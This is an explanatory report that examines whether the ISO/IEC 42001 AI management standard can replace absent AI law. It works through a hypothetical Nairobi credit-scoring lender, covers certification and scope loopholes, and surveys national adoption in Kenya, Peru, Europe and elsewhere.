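# Can international AI management standards substitute for law where no AI regulator exists?

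## The question and the basic terms

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing artificial intelligence (AI), published in December 2023 by two international bodies, ISO and IEC. It sets out the policies, roles, assessments and controls that an organisation should have for the AI it builds or uses. Together, these make up what the standard calls an AI management system. An organisation can follow the standard without being certified, or it can pay an outside auditor to check its arrangements and issue a certificate. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract says otherwise.

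Many governments have neither an AI law nor a regulator to enforce one. Writing a statute takes years and a regulator costs money, whereas the international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already exists, and national standards bodies in such countries are adopting it. This report asks whether the standard can substitute for the missing law. For that to happen, firms would have to adopt it voluntarily, auditors would have to catch the ones that fall short, and daily practice would have to change in ways that make the AI safer. There is still little direct evidence on AI, and most of what researchers know about this kind of scheme comes from three similar, older standards: ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

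### Who writes, who checks, who enforces

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, the organisations that publish a country's standards. It has one member per country, such as KEBS for Kenya and INACAL for Peru. Some of these bodies belong to the state and others are private associations, but ISO itself has no power to compel anyone. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. Because computing concerns both organisations, they run a joint committee on information technology, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI.

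Experts from business, government and universities draft the standards and settle them by consensus. The process is mostly calm, but governments do care who leads it. Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, described how China and the United States both wanted to lead SC 42. They ended up with an American secretariat, a chair who was a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing.

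ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify anyone. Certification bodies, which are firms or institutes, audit organisations against a standard and issue certificates. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies and grant accreditation, which is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. A regulator, by contrast, is a public authority with powers under a statute.

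Suppose a lender in Nairobi uses software to decide who gets a loan. ISO and IEC wrote the AI management standard it would follow, and the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) can publish that text as a Kenyan standard. The lender chooses and pays a certification body to audit it, and an accreditation body checks the certification body's work. This audit happens only if the lender agrees to it, whereas a regulator can inspect the lender without its consent, and the lender cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

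ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management-system standard. Such standards cover how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk, checks itself and corrects faults, but not how its product must perform. In a motorcycle helmet factory, for example, a product standard might set how hard a blow the helmet must absorb, while ISO 9001, a management-system standard, sets no such figure. Two lenders certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore run loan software of very different quality.

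Many laws regulate process, as such a standard does. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI governance in 135 countries, cites the Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code of 2025, which mandates risk assessments for AI systems. The difference between such a standard and a law must therefore lie in what happens to an organisation that skips the assessment.

### The five jobs of law

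A standard can be useful without being a substitute for law. To count as a substitute it has to do what law does, or enough of it that people end up about as well protected. When law works, it does five jobs:

1. It sets duties that bind the unwilling. A lender that would rather not test its software for bias has to test it anyway.
2. It detects breaches, through inspections, complaints and access to records that the lender would prefer to keep shut.
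3. It punishes breaches, ideally by enough that breaking the rule costs more than keeping it.
4. It compensates victims. An applicant whom the software wrongly turned down can have the decision reversed, or get money.
5. It rests on a public process that people can contest. Legislators argue over a bill in the open, voters can remove the legislators, and courts can overturn what officials do.

A bill that recently failed in Kenya illustrates several of these. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would have created an AI Commissioner with powers to register AI systems, audit them, investigate complaints and enforce compliance. Fines would have run up to 5 million Kenyan shillings or a percentage of annual turnover, and some offences, including harmful deepfakes, would have carried up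 to two years in prison. The Bill also went through a form of contestable process, in which a Senate committee examined it, objected to it and gave reasons.

The most important of these jobs is imposing duties on unwilling firms. Most of the others depend on it, because a voluntary scheme can audit and discipline only the firms that joined it. The lender most likely to do harm may well be one that never applied for a certificate. Cihon, who generally supports standards, conceded that without enforcement "malicious actors could simply disregard their provisions". A customer or public buyer can require a certificate from firms that would not otherwise seek one, but the compulsion then comes from the buyer and applies only to what the buyer purchases.

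The fair comparison for real certificates is with the law a country has or could plausibly get. Comparing them with ideal law is the opposite mistake, because a statute that no one enforces does the first job only on paper and hardly does the next three.

### Three kinds of regulatory gap

The phrase "no AI regulator" covers countries in quite different positions, and a standard would have different work to do in each.

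Kenya has no AI statute and no dedicated AI regulator. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and that legislation wait. The committee objected that the Bill's heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would push local developers out of a young market. Ngugi thought this worry reasonable, since Kenyan AI consists largely of startups on thin margins, but added that the gap the Bill was meant to close remains. That gap will probably persist for a while.

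An undated guide from the law firm CMS, *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, slightly overstates the gap when it says there is "no regulatory oversight of AI in Kenya", as its own list of existing laws suggests. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them, which would cover at least some of the Nairobi lender's applicants. Consumer law also applies, as does cybercrime law where an AI system counts as critical infrastructure. KEBS has had a draft AI code of practice out since 2024, and the Communications Authority has been moving towards rules for AI and digital platforms, according to Omelo, in *CA moves to regulate AI, digital platforms amid rising online risks*.

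South Africa is in a similar position but has stalled earlier, at the policy stage. The government published a draft national AI policy for comment in March 2026. In April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it after confirming that its reference list contained fictitious sources, and the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). Cabinet should get the new draft by March 2027, months later than first promised, and public comment will follow (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). In late November the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs, who are now considering a dedicated AI Act (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026). Any such Act is presumably some way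 off.

Elsewhere the rules exist, at least on paper, and the people to enforce them do not. Shoumya Chowdhury and Anmita Das, two former Bangladesh civil servants now at the University of Melbourne, collected examples in April 2026. Their title, *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, promises laws, though their four main cases are policies and strategies:

- Bangladesh's new policy provides for seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. The authors expect the proposed data governance authority to start with about a dozen officials, most with no background in machine learning.
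- Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023, and its cabinet approved it in February 2026. The Responsible AI Office in the strategy does not exist yet.
- Rwanda's policy needs an estimated $76.5 million over five years. By 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million.
- Indonesia's strategy dates from 2020 and called for an AI Ethics Council. There is still no council.

The European Union has a binding AI law, but many member states have been slow to set up the bodies that enforce it. The EU's AI Act required member states to meet a set of governance milestones by August 2025, and Chowdhury and Das count only eight of the 27 that had formally designated enforcement bodies. *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), a survey of 21 member states by the regulatory research firm Cullen International, shows that four had a national AI law in force by the following summer. Ten more had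 bills pending that would name the authorities, define their powers and provide for sanctions. The AI Act applies in all of these countries regardless, so the legal duties exist even where the means of enforcing them do not. A standard might help by providing private auditors where a state has too few inspectors, whereas in Kenya it would also have to supply the duties themselves.

Other governments could write an AI law but prefer to rely on existing law. Singapore is the usual example. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes its mix of voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain this choice, since Adams and colleagues note that a Singaporean exercise in 2025 tested the safety of AI systems across ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries. A standard is most likely to work in a country like this, because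 courts and sector regulators support it. For the same reason, success in Singapore would be weak evidence that the standard could work on its own in Nairobi.

The available worldwide figure for countries with binding AI laws is not very good. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, compiled in early 2026, counts 33 of 178 countries under comprehensive AI legislation, 27 of them because they belong to the EU. Comparitech is a commercial review site with its own scoring system, and the total depends heavily on how "comprehensive" is defined. For instance, it treats China as a country with national AI legislation, while Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) puts China among the jurisdictions that regulate AI through amendments and secondary legislation.

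Counts with a narrower scope are more reliable. Four of the 14 jurisdictions in the Cullen comparison, including Singapore, rely solely on voluntary schemes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers only rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and finds that ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding rule in force.

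The broadest evidence comes from Adams and colleagues, whose data run to September 2025. For each topic, such as children's rights, safety or redress, they checked whether each country had a framework and whether it was binding. In developing countries, 78% of the frameworks they found were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed countries. Peru, which has a binding decree, is an exception. They found independent oversight bodies in only 28 countries, and standards or certification mechanisms in 23. The exact number of AI laws is uncertain, but only a minority of countries have a comprehensive one, and even fewer have an independent body overseeing AI.

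### What people expect of standards

The hopeful view is that standards can fill the gap. Firms often respond faster to customers, insurers and foreign partners than to ministries, and standards bring expertise that a small government would struggle to hire. Standards can also be written fairly quickly. Cihon put the normal time at no more than four years, and contrasted this with the nearly 40 years that passed before the OECD's privacy principles had substantive enforcement.

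Cihon himself made a more limited claim, calling standards a first step that complements government action. Many people hold some version of this middle view, in which working to a standard prepares firms and auditors for a later statute, because firms form habits and auditors gain practice. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that soft law in general can set priorities and build consensus but cannot, on its own, create binding rights or hold anyone to account.

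The third view is that standards give a false appearance of control. Chowdhury and Das write that an unenforceable framework "tells citizens protection exists when it does not". They are writing about government policies, but the same worry applies to a certificate, which is designed to reassure. Vilas Dhar adds, in a foreword to the *Global Index*, that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the political pressure to turn it into protection can fade. Kenya's Senate, which is waiting for a national policy, might treat a published AI standard as groundwork for the statute or as a reason not to hurry.

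## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

The first job of law is to set duties, and whether ISO/IEC 42001 can do this depends on what it requires of an organisation. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without changes. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures an organisation can take to manage a risk, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them.

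The clauses share their numbering, titles and much of their wording with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. A firm already certified to either standard has therefore done part of the work, but the shared wording also makes the requirements rather abstract. Fairness, for instance, appears in the introduction and the guidance but not in any of the seven clauses or the 38 controls. By contrast, clause 4 explicitly requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

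Suppose the Nairobi lender's credit-scoring model approves 62% of the men who apply and 50% of the women, a gap of 12 percentage points. Something such as shorter credit histories among the women may explain the gap, but it may still be unfair. Suppose also that no law in force settles whether the gap is unfair, and that the lender now wants a certificate.

### Clauses 4 to 6: context, leadership and planning

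Clause 4 concerns the organisation's context. The lender has to identify the internal and external issues that affect its AI, the purpose of each AI system and its own role, which here is both developer and user. It also has to identify the interested parties, such as applicants, investors and the data protection authority, and what each requires. It then has to decide which of those requirements it will address and write down the scope of its AI management system. For now, we assume that the scope includes the credit-scoring model.

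Clause 5 requires top management to issue a written AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose and include commitments to meet "applicable requirements" and to keep improving the AI management system. Top management must also assign responsibility for conforming to the standard and for reporting on how well the management system works. The lender can include equal treatment of women in its policy but does not have to.

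Clause 6, on planning, matters most here because it requires the lender to address the gap. It starts with risk criteria, the lender's own rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The lender might, for example, decide that approval rates for two groups may differ by up to 15 percentage points, as long as the model predicts repayment better than its loan officers did. No clause gives a maximum difference or a method for setting one.

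The lender then carries out an AI risk assessment. It identifies risks that bear on its AI objectives, which it also sets itself. For each risk, it estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, judges the likelihood, and compares the result with its criteria. The method has to be consistent enough for repeat assessments to give comparable results. The 12-point gap is within the lender's limit of 15.

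In a separate AI system impact assessment, the lender must determine what the model's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. This duty is the most likely to reveal the gap, since the guidance in Annex B lists fairness and financial consequences among the areas to consider and mentions access to loans as an example. But no clause instructs the lender to calculate approval rates by sex. An auditor could object to an assessment that ignored groups altogether, but would have a harder time insisting on that particular statistic. The lender also decides who may see the result, so the women it turned down may never learn of the gap.

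Organisations can find more detailed advice in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published in May 2025. It includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits, an example template and an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 42001. It offers only guidance, so an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following it.

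The final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, advised organisations to consider a new assessment when a system's data, users or intended use change, and to carry it out before making the change. This is useful for a lender that retrains its model every few months. The draft also accepted that an organisation's appetite for risk can influence how it assesses impacts, and allowed for organisations that assess only "high-risk" systems, provided they document what they mean by the term.

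In practice, organisations may well apply the assessment only to systems with high potential impact. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with American guidance and EU law, describes the assessment as a requirement for those systems, although clause 6 contains no such limit. If auditors accept that reading, the lender also gets to decide whether its model is high-impact.

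### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Clause 6 also requires the lender to choose controls for the risks it has found, check them against Annex A for omissions, and draw up a treatment plan. A designated manager must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. In this example, the manager signs a document that accepts a 12-point gap between men and women. That is presumably more than many lenders do today, and it makes it harder for the manager to claim later that nobody knew about the gap.

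The controls in Annex A cover nine areas:

- AI policies
- roles and the reporting of concerns
- resources, including data, tools and staff
- impact assessment
- the life cycle of the AI system, from design to monitoring
- data quality and provenance
- information for users and other interested parties
- responsible use
- suppliers and customers

Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something, such as its test methods or the origin of its data. A few require more. One requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's AI, and the guidance on it is fairly demanding, covering anonymity, powers to investigate and protection from reprisals. Another requires a way for outsiders to report harm, which rejected applicants in Nairobi could use, though the control does not entitle them to an answer. A third requires the lender to keep event logs at least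 while the model is in use.

None of the 38 controls in Annex A is compulsory in itself. An organisation can skip controls or design its own. Its Statement of Applicability lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including some and excluding others. The lender might include the control on data quality because its model learns from past loans. It might exclude the one on communicating incidents to users because the only users are its own loan officers, whom its ordinary procedures already reach. Dropping all four controls on impact assessment would gain it little, because clauses 6 and 8 would still require the assessments.

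The guidance in Annex B has less force because an organisation can disregard it without explaining why, but it contains the passage most relevant to the lender. It advises organisations to consider the effect of bias and to adjust the model and data as necessary until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case", so a lender that already considers 12 points acceptable would not need to adjust anything.

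### Clauses 7 to 10: running and checking the system

The remaining clauses cover how the lender carries out the plan day to day. Clause 7, on support, requires the lender to provide enough resources, to keep evidence that the people doing the work are competent, and to make staff aware of the AI policy. The lender must also decide what to communicate about its AI, to whom and when, and keep its documents up to date and secure.

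Clause 8, on operation, requires the lender to put its planned controls into effect, repeat the risk and impact assessments at the intervals it has chosen or when it proposes a significant change, and keep the results. If it bought the model from a software company, it would have to keep control over what that supplier provides, so the management system would still cover the outsourced model.

Clause 9 covers performance evaluation. The lender decides what to measure, how and how often. It then runs internal audits, which compare its practice with the standard and with its own rules. The auditors can be employees or contractors, but the lender must choose them so that the audit is objective and impartial. Top management must review the whole management system at planned intervals, looking at trends in audit results and past faults, and record what it decides.

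Clause 10, on improvement, requires the lender to respond to any nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The lender must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, consider whether the same fault exists elsewhere and check that the remedy worked. A missed internal audit would trigger this procedure. Harm to applicants, such as 1,200 fewer loans to women, would trigger it only if it also breached a requirement.

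### Why the lender can keep the gap

An outside auditor would have many things to check. The table below gives examples of faults the auditor could raise, alongside the decisions the standard leaves to the lender.

| Subject | Possible nonconformity | The lender's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | The lender has no criteria, or never compared the model's risks with them | How large an approval gap is acceptable |
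| Impact assessment | The lender made a major change to the model without a new assessment | How serious the effect on women is, and who may read about it |
| Controls | The Statement of Applicability omits a control from Annex A and gives no reason | Which controls are necessary |
| Competence | The lender has no evidence that its risk assessor is qualified | What qualifications the job needs |
| Monitoring | The plan promises quarterly checks of approval rates, but the records show one in a year | What to measure, and how often |
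| Correction | The lender fixed a fault without looking into its cause | Which remedy suits the fault |

The lender in the example has avoided all of these faults. It measured the gap, compared it with its limit, had a manager accept the remaining risk and scheduled another check. It can therefore get its certificate without approving loans for any more women. The standard sets no minimum performance for any AI system and bans no use of AI. It mentions prohibited uses only in a note to clause 4, among the legal requirements that an organisation may need to take into account.

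A competitor with the same 12-point gap but a self-imposed limit of five points could fare worse in an audit. Its records would show that it was breaking its own rule, and clause 9 requires internal audits against the organisation's own rules as well as the standard. An auditor could raise a nonconformity against the competitor but not the first lender, although their models treat women identically. This gives firms a reason to set limits they already meet.

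An assertive auditor would have some room to argue. The standard's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied" by custom, and equal treatment of borrowers could be one of them. The auditor could also reject criteria that fail to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, such as a limit of 100 points. But clause 4 lets the lender decide which of its interested parties' requirements it will address, and a limit of 15 points separates some gaps from others, so an auditor who insisted on five points would be applying a personal view rather than the text.

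The outcome could be different in a country with stronger law. If a statute capped the gap at five points, the cap would be one of the applicable requirements that the lender's policy must commit to meeting, and the lender's AI objectives would have to take it into account. Dhiman writes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contracts or, in the EU, law. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use. In Nairobi, the Data Protection Act's rule on automated decisions would supply some of what the standard leaves open, but not a maximum gap.

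The standard gets much of its substance from law, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it can replace law. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an undated guide for businesses from Estonia's standards body, EVS, states that the standard "does not replace laws or regulations" and presents it as a framework for meeting obligations that organisations already have. The lender in Nairobi has few such obligations specific to AI.

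### A scope that leaves the model out

So far the lender has been fairly conscientious, because it put the credit-scoring model in scope. It could instead have limited the scope to the chatbot that answers customers' questions. It would then have written a policy for the chatbot, assessed its risks and impacts, and invited an auditor to check the results. The risk assessment, impact assessment and Statement of Applicability would not have covered the credit-scoring model, and the 12-point gap would never have come up.

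The definitions in the Bureau of Indian Standards text make such a narrow scope workable. Where an AI management system covers only part of a larger entity, "organization" refers to that part alone, and "top management" refers to the people who run it. The head of customer service could therefore sign the AI policy without involving the lender's chief executive.

Clause 4 requires the lender to consider its context and its interested parties' requirements when it sets the scope of its AI management system, so an auditor might well ask why the scope excludes lending. But the lender only has to consider these matters, and although it must put the scope in writing, the clause does not require it to publish the scope. An applicant who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the lender's website may reasonably assume that the certificate covers the software that turned her down.

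A firm can have good reasons for choosing a narrow scope. One with 50 AI systems may want to begin with two and add the others as its staff gain experience. But a firm with something to hide can choose the same scope, and the standard gives an auditor little basis for telling the two firms apart.

### Certifying an organisation and certifying a system

Even when the model is in scope, the certificate covers the lender's management, not the model itself. Dhiman draws this distinction, as do Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) write in *CEDAR-42001* that a conformity assessment does not validate the safety or security of the system that the organisation manages. These are interpretations of the standard's text, not findings from audits, but the clauses support them.

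The standard itself blurs the distinction between an organisation and its AI systems in one place. Annex D suggests that combining an AI management system with ISO 9001 can greatly strengthen a "customer's confidence in an organization or AI system". Confidence in the organisation might be reasonable, but confidence in the system requires evidence about how it performs, such as error rates or approval rates by group. A firm can conform to the standard without showing its customers either.

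Surve and colleagues propose CEDAR-42001, a method for getting more information from audits of AI that controls physical machines, such as warehouse robots and self-driving cars. They broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. For each question, the assessor first gives an ordinary audit finding, from conformity to major nonconformity, then records which part of the system it concerns, such as the sensors, the decision-making or the people supervising the machine. The assessor also scores how well the practice works on five dimensions, including whether anyone monitors it and whether it improves. Fixed rules turn these entries into a recommended action and a target, which is higher where failure would be more dangerous.

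They tried it on Meridian Robotics, a company they invented, with policies, risk registers and some contradictory records. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%. Only 49 of those 143 answers, about a third, reached the authors' category of high assurance, which depends on monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system. Other ways of defining that category gave between 22% and 46%. Because the authors also wrote the scoring rules, these percentages are no guide to real firms. But the case shows how a firm can satisfy most clauses and still have serious weaknesses. Meridian did not monitor how its AI models performed in use. It had also left out of scope the communication network that carried stop commands to its robots, much as the lender left out its credit-scoring model.

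The authors then applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the American company Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Its software had lost track of where she was, and remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished. Investigators later criticised how Cruise communicated and reported the incident.

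Using public records, Surve and colleagues could answer only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. The problems fell into four groups: governance, perception, decision-making and human supervision. This grouping shows which part of the system needs work, which an ordinary list of nonconformities by clause would not. For example, poor disclosure to outsiders and the decision to pull over both counted as major nonconformities, but fixing the first requires better reporting rules and fixing the second requires changes to the control software.

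The exercise does not show that such an audit would have prevented the accident. The authors knew what had gone wrong, drew on reports that concentrate on failures, and did not treat Cruise as a company with a conforming AI management system. They present the exercise as a demonstration and do not claim that the method predicts accidents. They also have not shown that two assessors would score the same evidence alike. More importantly, CEDAR-42001 still relies on management records. Assessors can use it to identify where the machine should be tested, but it does not include those tests.

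Autischer and colleagues did test a system, software that reads facial expressions for an interactive film. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, whose questions concern an individual AI application rather than the firm behind it. They rebuilt the software, assessed it for reliability and fairness, and found that the original data contained too little information on race and age to judge fairness. Technical testing then found further weaknesses, including inconsistent performance. After they changed the data and the model, the new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for both reliability and fairness. Although the developers assessed their own work and covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, the assessment led to changes in the software as well as the paperwork.

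A comparable test in Nairobi would require the lender to record applicants' sex, calculate approval rates for men and women, and show the auditor the difference. The lender could then no longer leave the gap unmeasured, however well it kept its risk register. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the lender would still decide whether a 12-point gap is too large.

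## How countries adopt the standard as a national standard

National standards bodies can give ISO/IEC 42001 a local number and official status, and many have done so in the three years since it came out. They normally keep the wording the same, so the lender in Nairobi would be working with the same clauses under a Kenyan title.

### From international text to national number

The procedure is similar in most countries. A committee of the national standards body, with members from firms, universities and government, proposes the international text as a national standard. The body then invites public comment on the draft. If the committee is satisfied, the body approves the text, gives it a national number and publishes it. For ISO/IEC 42001, identical adoption appears to be the norm, which means the technical content is unchanged and the national body adds at most a cover page, a foreword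 or a translation. ISO and IEC also allow modified adoption, but the national body must declare its changes.

The catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) gives a date for each step of its adoption. The public enquiry closed on 4 February 2026. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text as a European standard on 13 March "without any modification". The national stage began on 31 March, and Slovenia's standards institute published the standard on 7 May, with a cover page in Slovenian and the text in English.

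Kenya's Standards Act adds a legal formality. The National Standards Council declares Kenya Standards in the official gazette, and they take effect when the notice appears. The notice gives only each standard's number and title.

The public enquiry resembles the consultation on a bill, but the public has much less influence. Suppose a Kenyan consumer group objects that clause 6 lets a lender decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. A Senate committee could amend a bill to address this, but KEBS could not rewrite clause 6 and still call the result an identical adoption. It could reject the text or publish a modified version, though modifying it would lose some of the benefit of sharing a standard with other countries. SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI, settled the content before any Kenyan enquiry could begin. Identical adoption therefore does little to fulfil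 the fifth job of law, which is to rest on a public process that people can contest.

### Why adoption is cheap and common

A standards body that adopts an international text avoids most of the work of writing one, and it can adopt many at once. A single notice in the Kenya Gazette's *Declaration of Kenya Standards* (2024), dated 16 July 2024, declared hundreds of standards on subjects from peanut butter to gas cylinders. Many were ISO or IEC texts. At least two concerned AI: a framework for managing data over its life cycle, and guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems, which ISO and IEC had published only that year. By comparison, Kenya's only AI bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), and eight months later a committee recommended dropping it.

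Countries also adopt standards to help their exporters. Omelo (2026) reported in *Firms told ISO standards key for global trade* that Kenya is adopting more ISO management systems, partly to widen its export markets. Foreign customers may well recognise an ISO number even if they have never heard of a Kenyan code of practice.

World trade law pushes in the same direction. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, aims to stop countries from using peculiar local requirements to keep out foreign goods. Two parts of it encourage adoption:

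- **Article 2.4** covers technical regulations, the product or process requirements that a state makes compulsory. Where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, members must use it as a basis for their regulations, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective.
- **Annex 3** is a code of good practice for standards bodies. It applies much the same rule to voluntary standards and calls for at least 60 days of public comment before a body adopts one.

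Following an international standard also helps a country defend its technical regulations in a trade dispute. Under Article 2.5, a technical regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows such a standard and pursues a recognised objective, such as safety.

Peru won a case against the EU under Article 2.4. EU rules reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters, although an international food standard let exporters of other species use names such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU should have used the international standard as a basis for its rules. A government that writes its own requirements where an international standard exists risks a similar complaint.

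For AI management, however, the legal pressure is probably weaker than it looks. The Agreement covers products and the processes for making them, but not services, and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages itself. Because lending is a service, it is debatable whether the Agreement would apply at all to a Kenyan standard on managing credit-scoring software. Under Article 12.4, developing countries also should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. Kenya could probably write its own AI management standard without much legal risk, so cost and recognition abroad are more likely reasons for adopting ISO's.

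The Agreement could matter more if Kenya later passes compulsory requirements for AI products, because Article 2.4 would put pressure on Kenya to base them on whatever relevant international standards exist by then. A standard that a country adopted cheaply as a stopgap could therefore shape the law that replaces it.

### Which countries have adopted it

Australia was among the first countries to adopt the standard. Standards Australia (2024) announced its version on 16 February 2024, about two months after the international text came out. India's edition followed later that year. In July 2025, Inacal announced the Peruvian version as the country's first technical standard for AI management (*Primera norma técnica para sistemas de inteligencia artificial en el Perú*, 2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie told its clients in September 2025 that Colombia had adopted the standard.

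The evidence for Kenya is less direct. In April 2024, the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) circulated a draft, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications*, which lists the standard among its sources under a Kenyan number. This indicates that KEBS had adopted the standard or was about to, but it does not show when the National Standards Council declared it.

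In Europe, national standards bodies adopt a common European version. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Information technology* (2026) already lists British, Dutch, Irish, Spanish and Swedish versions.

| Country or region | Designation | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Announced 16 February 2024 | Standards Australia |
| Kenya | KS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Cited by April 2024; date of declaration unclear | Kenya Bureau of Standards |
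| India | IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 2024 | Bureau of Indian Standards |
| Peru | NTP-ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | Announced July 2025 | Inacal |
| Colombia | Number not stated | Reported September 2025 | Baker McKenzie |
| Europe | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | Approved 13 March 2026 | ISO/IEC, Slovenian edition |
| Slovenia | SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | Published 7 May 2026 | ISO/IEC, Slovenian edition |

The European entry covers 34 countries. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, required the national bodies of these countries to adopt the text by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The 34 include several countries outside the EU, such as Serbia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. One European decision can therefore add 34 countries to a list of adopters, so a long list is not evidence that many governments have examined the standard and found it adequate.

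Adopting the standard nationally does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. The European rules require standards bodies to publish the text, but don't require any company to follow it. The lender in Nairobi could ignore KS ISO/IEC 42001 without breaking any rule. In Peru, any obligation to use the standard comes from a separate legal mandate, not from Inacal's approval.

Announcements of adoption tend to obscure this. Baker McKenzie wrote that organisations in Colombia "can now adopt" the standard, but a Colombian company could already have bought the international text and hired a foreign auditor to certify it. Standards Australia went further and said that following its version would help companies "ensure regulatory compliance", but a management-system standard cannot ensure compliance. Adoption does have practical benefits. For example, Standards Australia planned a training course,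 and adoption gives ministries a national document to cite in a regulation or tender.

### Kenya's own code of practice

Kenya also tried to write its own AI standard. On 8 April 2024, KEBS released the draft code of practice, DKS 3007:2024, for public comment. Kenya had no AI law at the time, and the Artificial Intelligence Bill did not appear in the gazette until 19 February 2026 (Latif, 2026, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*).

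The drafting committee had members from KEBS and 14 other organisations, including the airports authority, the national library service, two universities, some technology companies, the Office of the President and a sugar company. The data protection regulator, banks and consumer associations were not represented. Loan applicants would have had to rely on the public comment period to raise any concerns.

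The draft was more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about testing. It recommended adversarial testing, where testers try to make a system fail, and cross-validation, which checks how well a model handles data it has not seen. It also defined fairness as treatment or outcomes that respect facts and social norms and do not result from favouritism or "unjust discrimination". That definition would at least have given the lender a reason to consider fairness, although it does not settle whether a 12-point gap is unjust. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*, an entry in a database of digital policies, describes the testing as required, but the draft's scope clause describes its contents as recommendations.

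Much of the draft's wording came from abroad. Its scope clause and the opening of its introduction repeat sentences from ISO/IEC 42001 almost word for word. Its other sources included the EU's AI Act and a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute. KEBS was mostly adapting existing material, but even this took a good deal of work.

The public review ran until 13 June 2024, slightly longer than the 60 days in the WTO's code of good practice. Kenya also notified the draft to the WTO, giving "quality requirements" as its objective, according to TBT WTO Indonesia's *DKS 3007:2024*. The Kenya Bureau of Standards warned in its *Cover Letter for Public Review Draft Standards* (2024) that the text could change and that nobody should use it as a Kenya Standard. Product Compliance Institute's *Kenya*, a notice for businesses, nevertheless described the draft as a newly published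 national standard, while also giving 30 September 2024 as the proposed date of adoption.

The standard was not adopted by that date. In January 2025, officials, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Nairobi for four days to review the comments and finalise the text. Musumba reported in *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence* that the UK Foreign Office funded the workshop and that KEBS would have the finished standard gazetted in March or April 2025.

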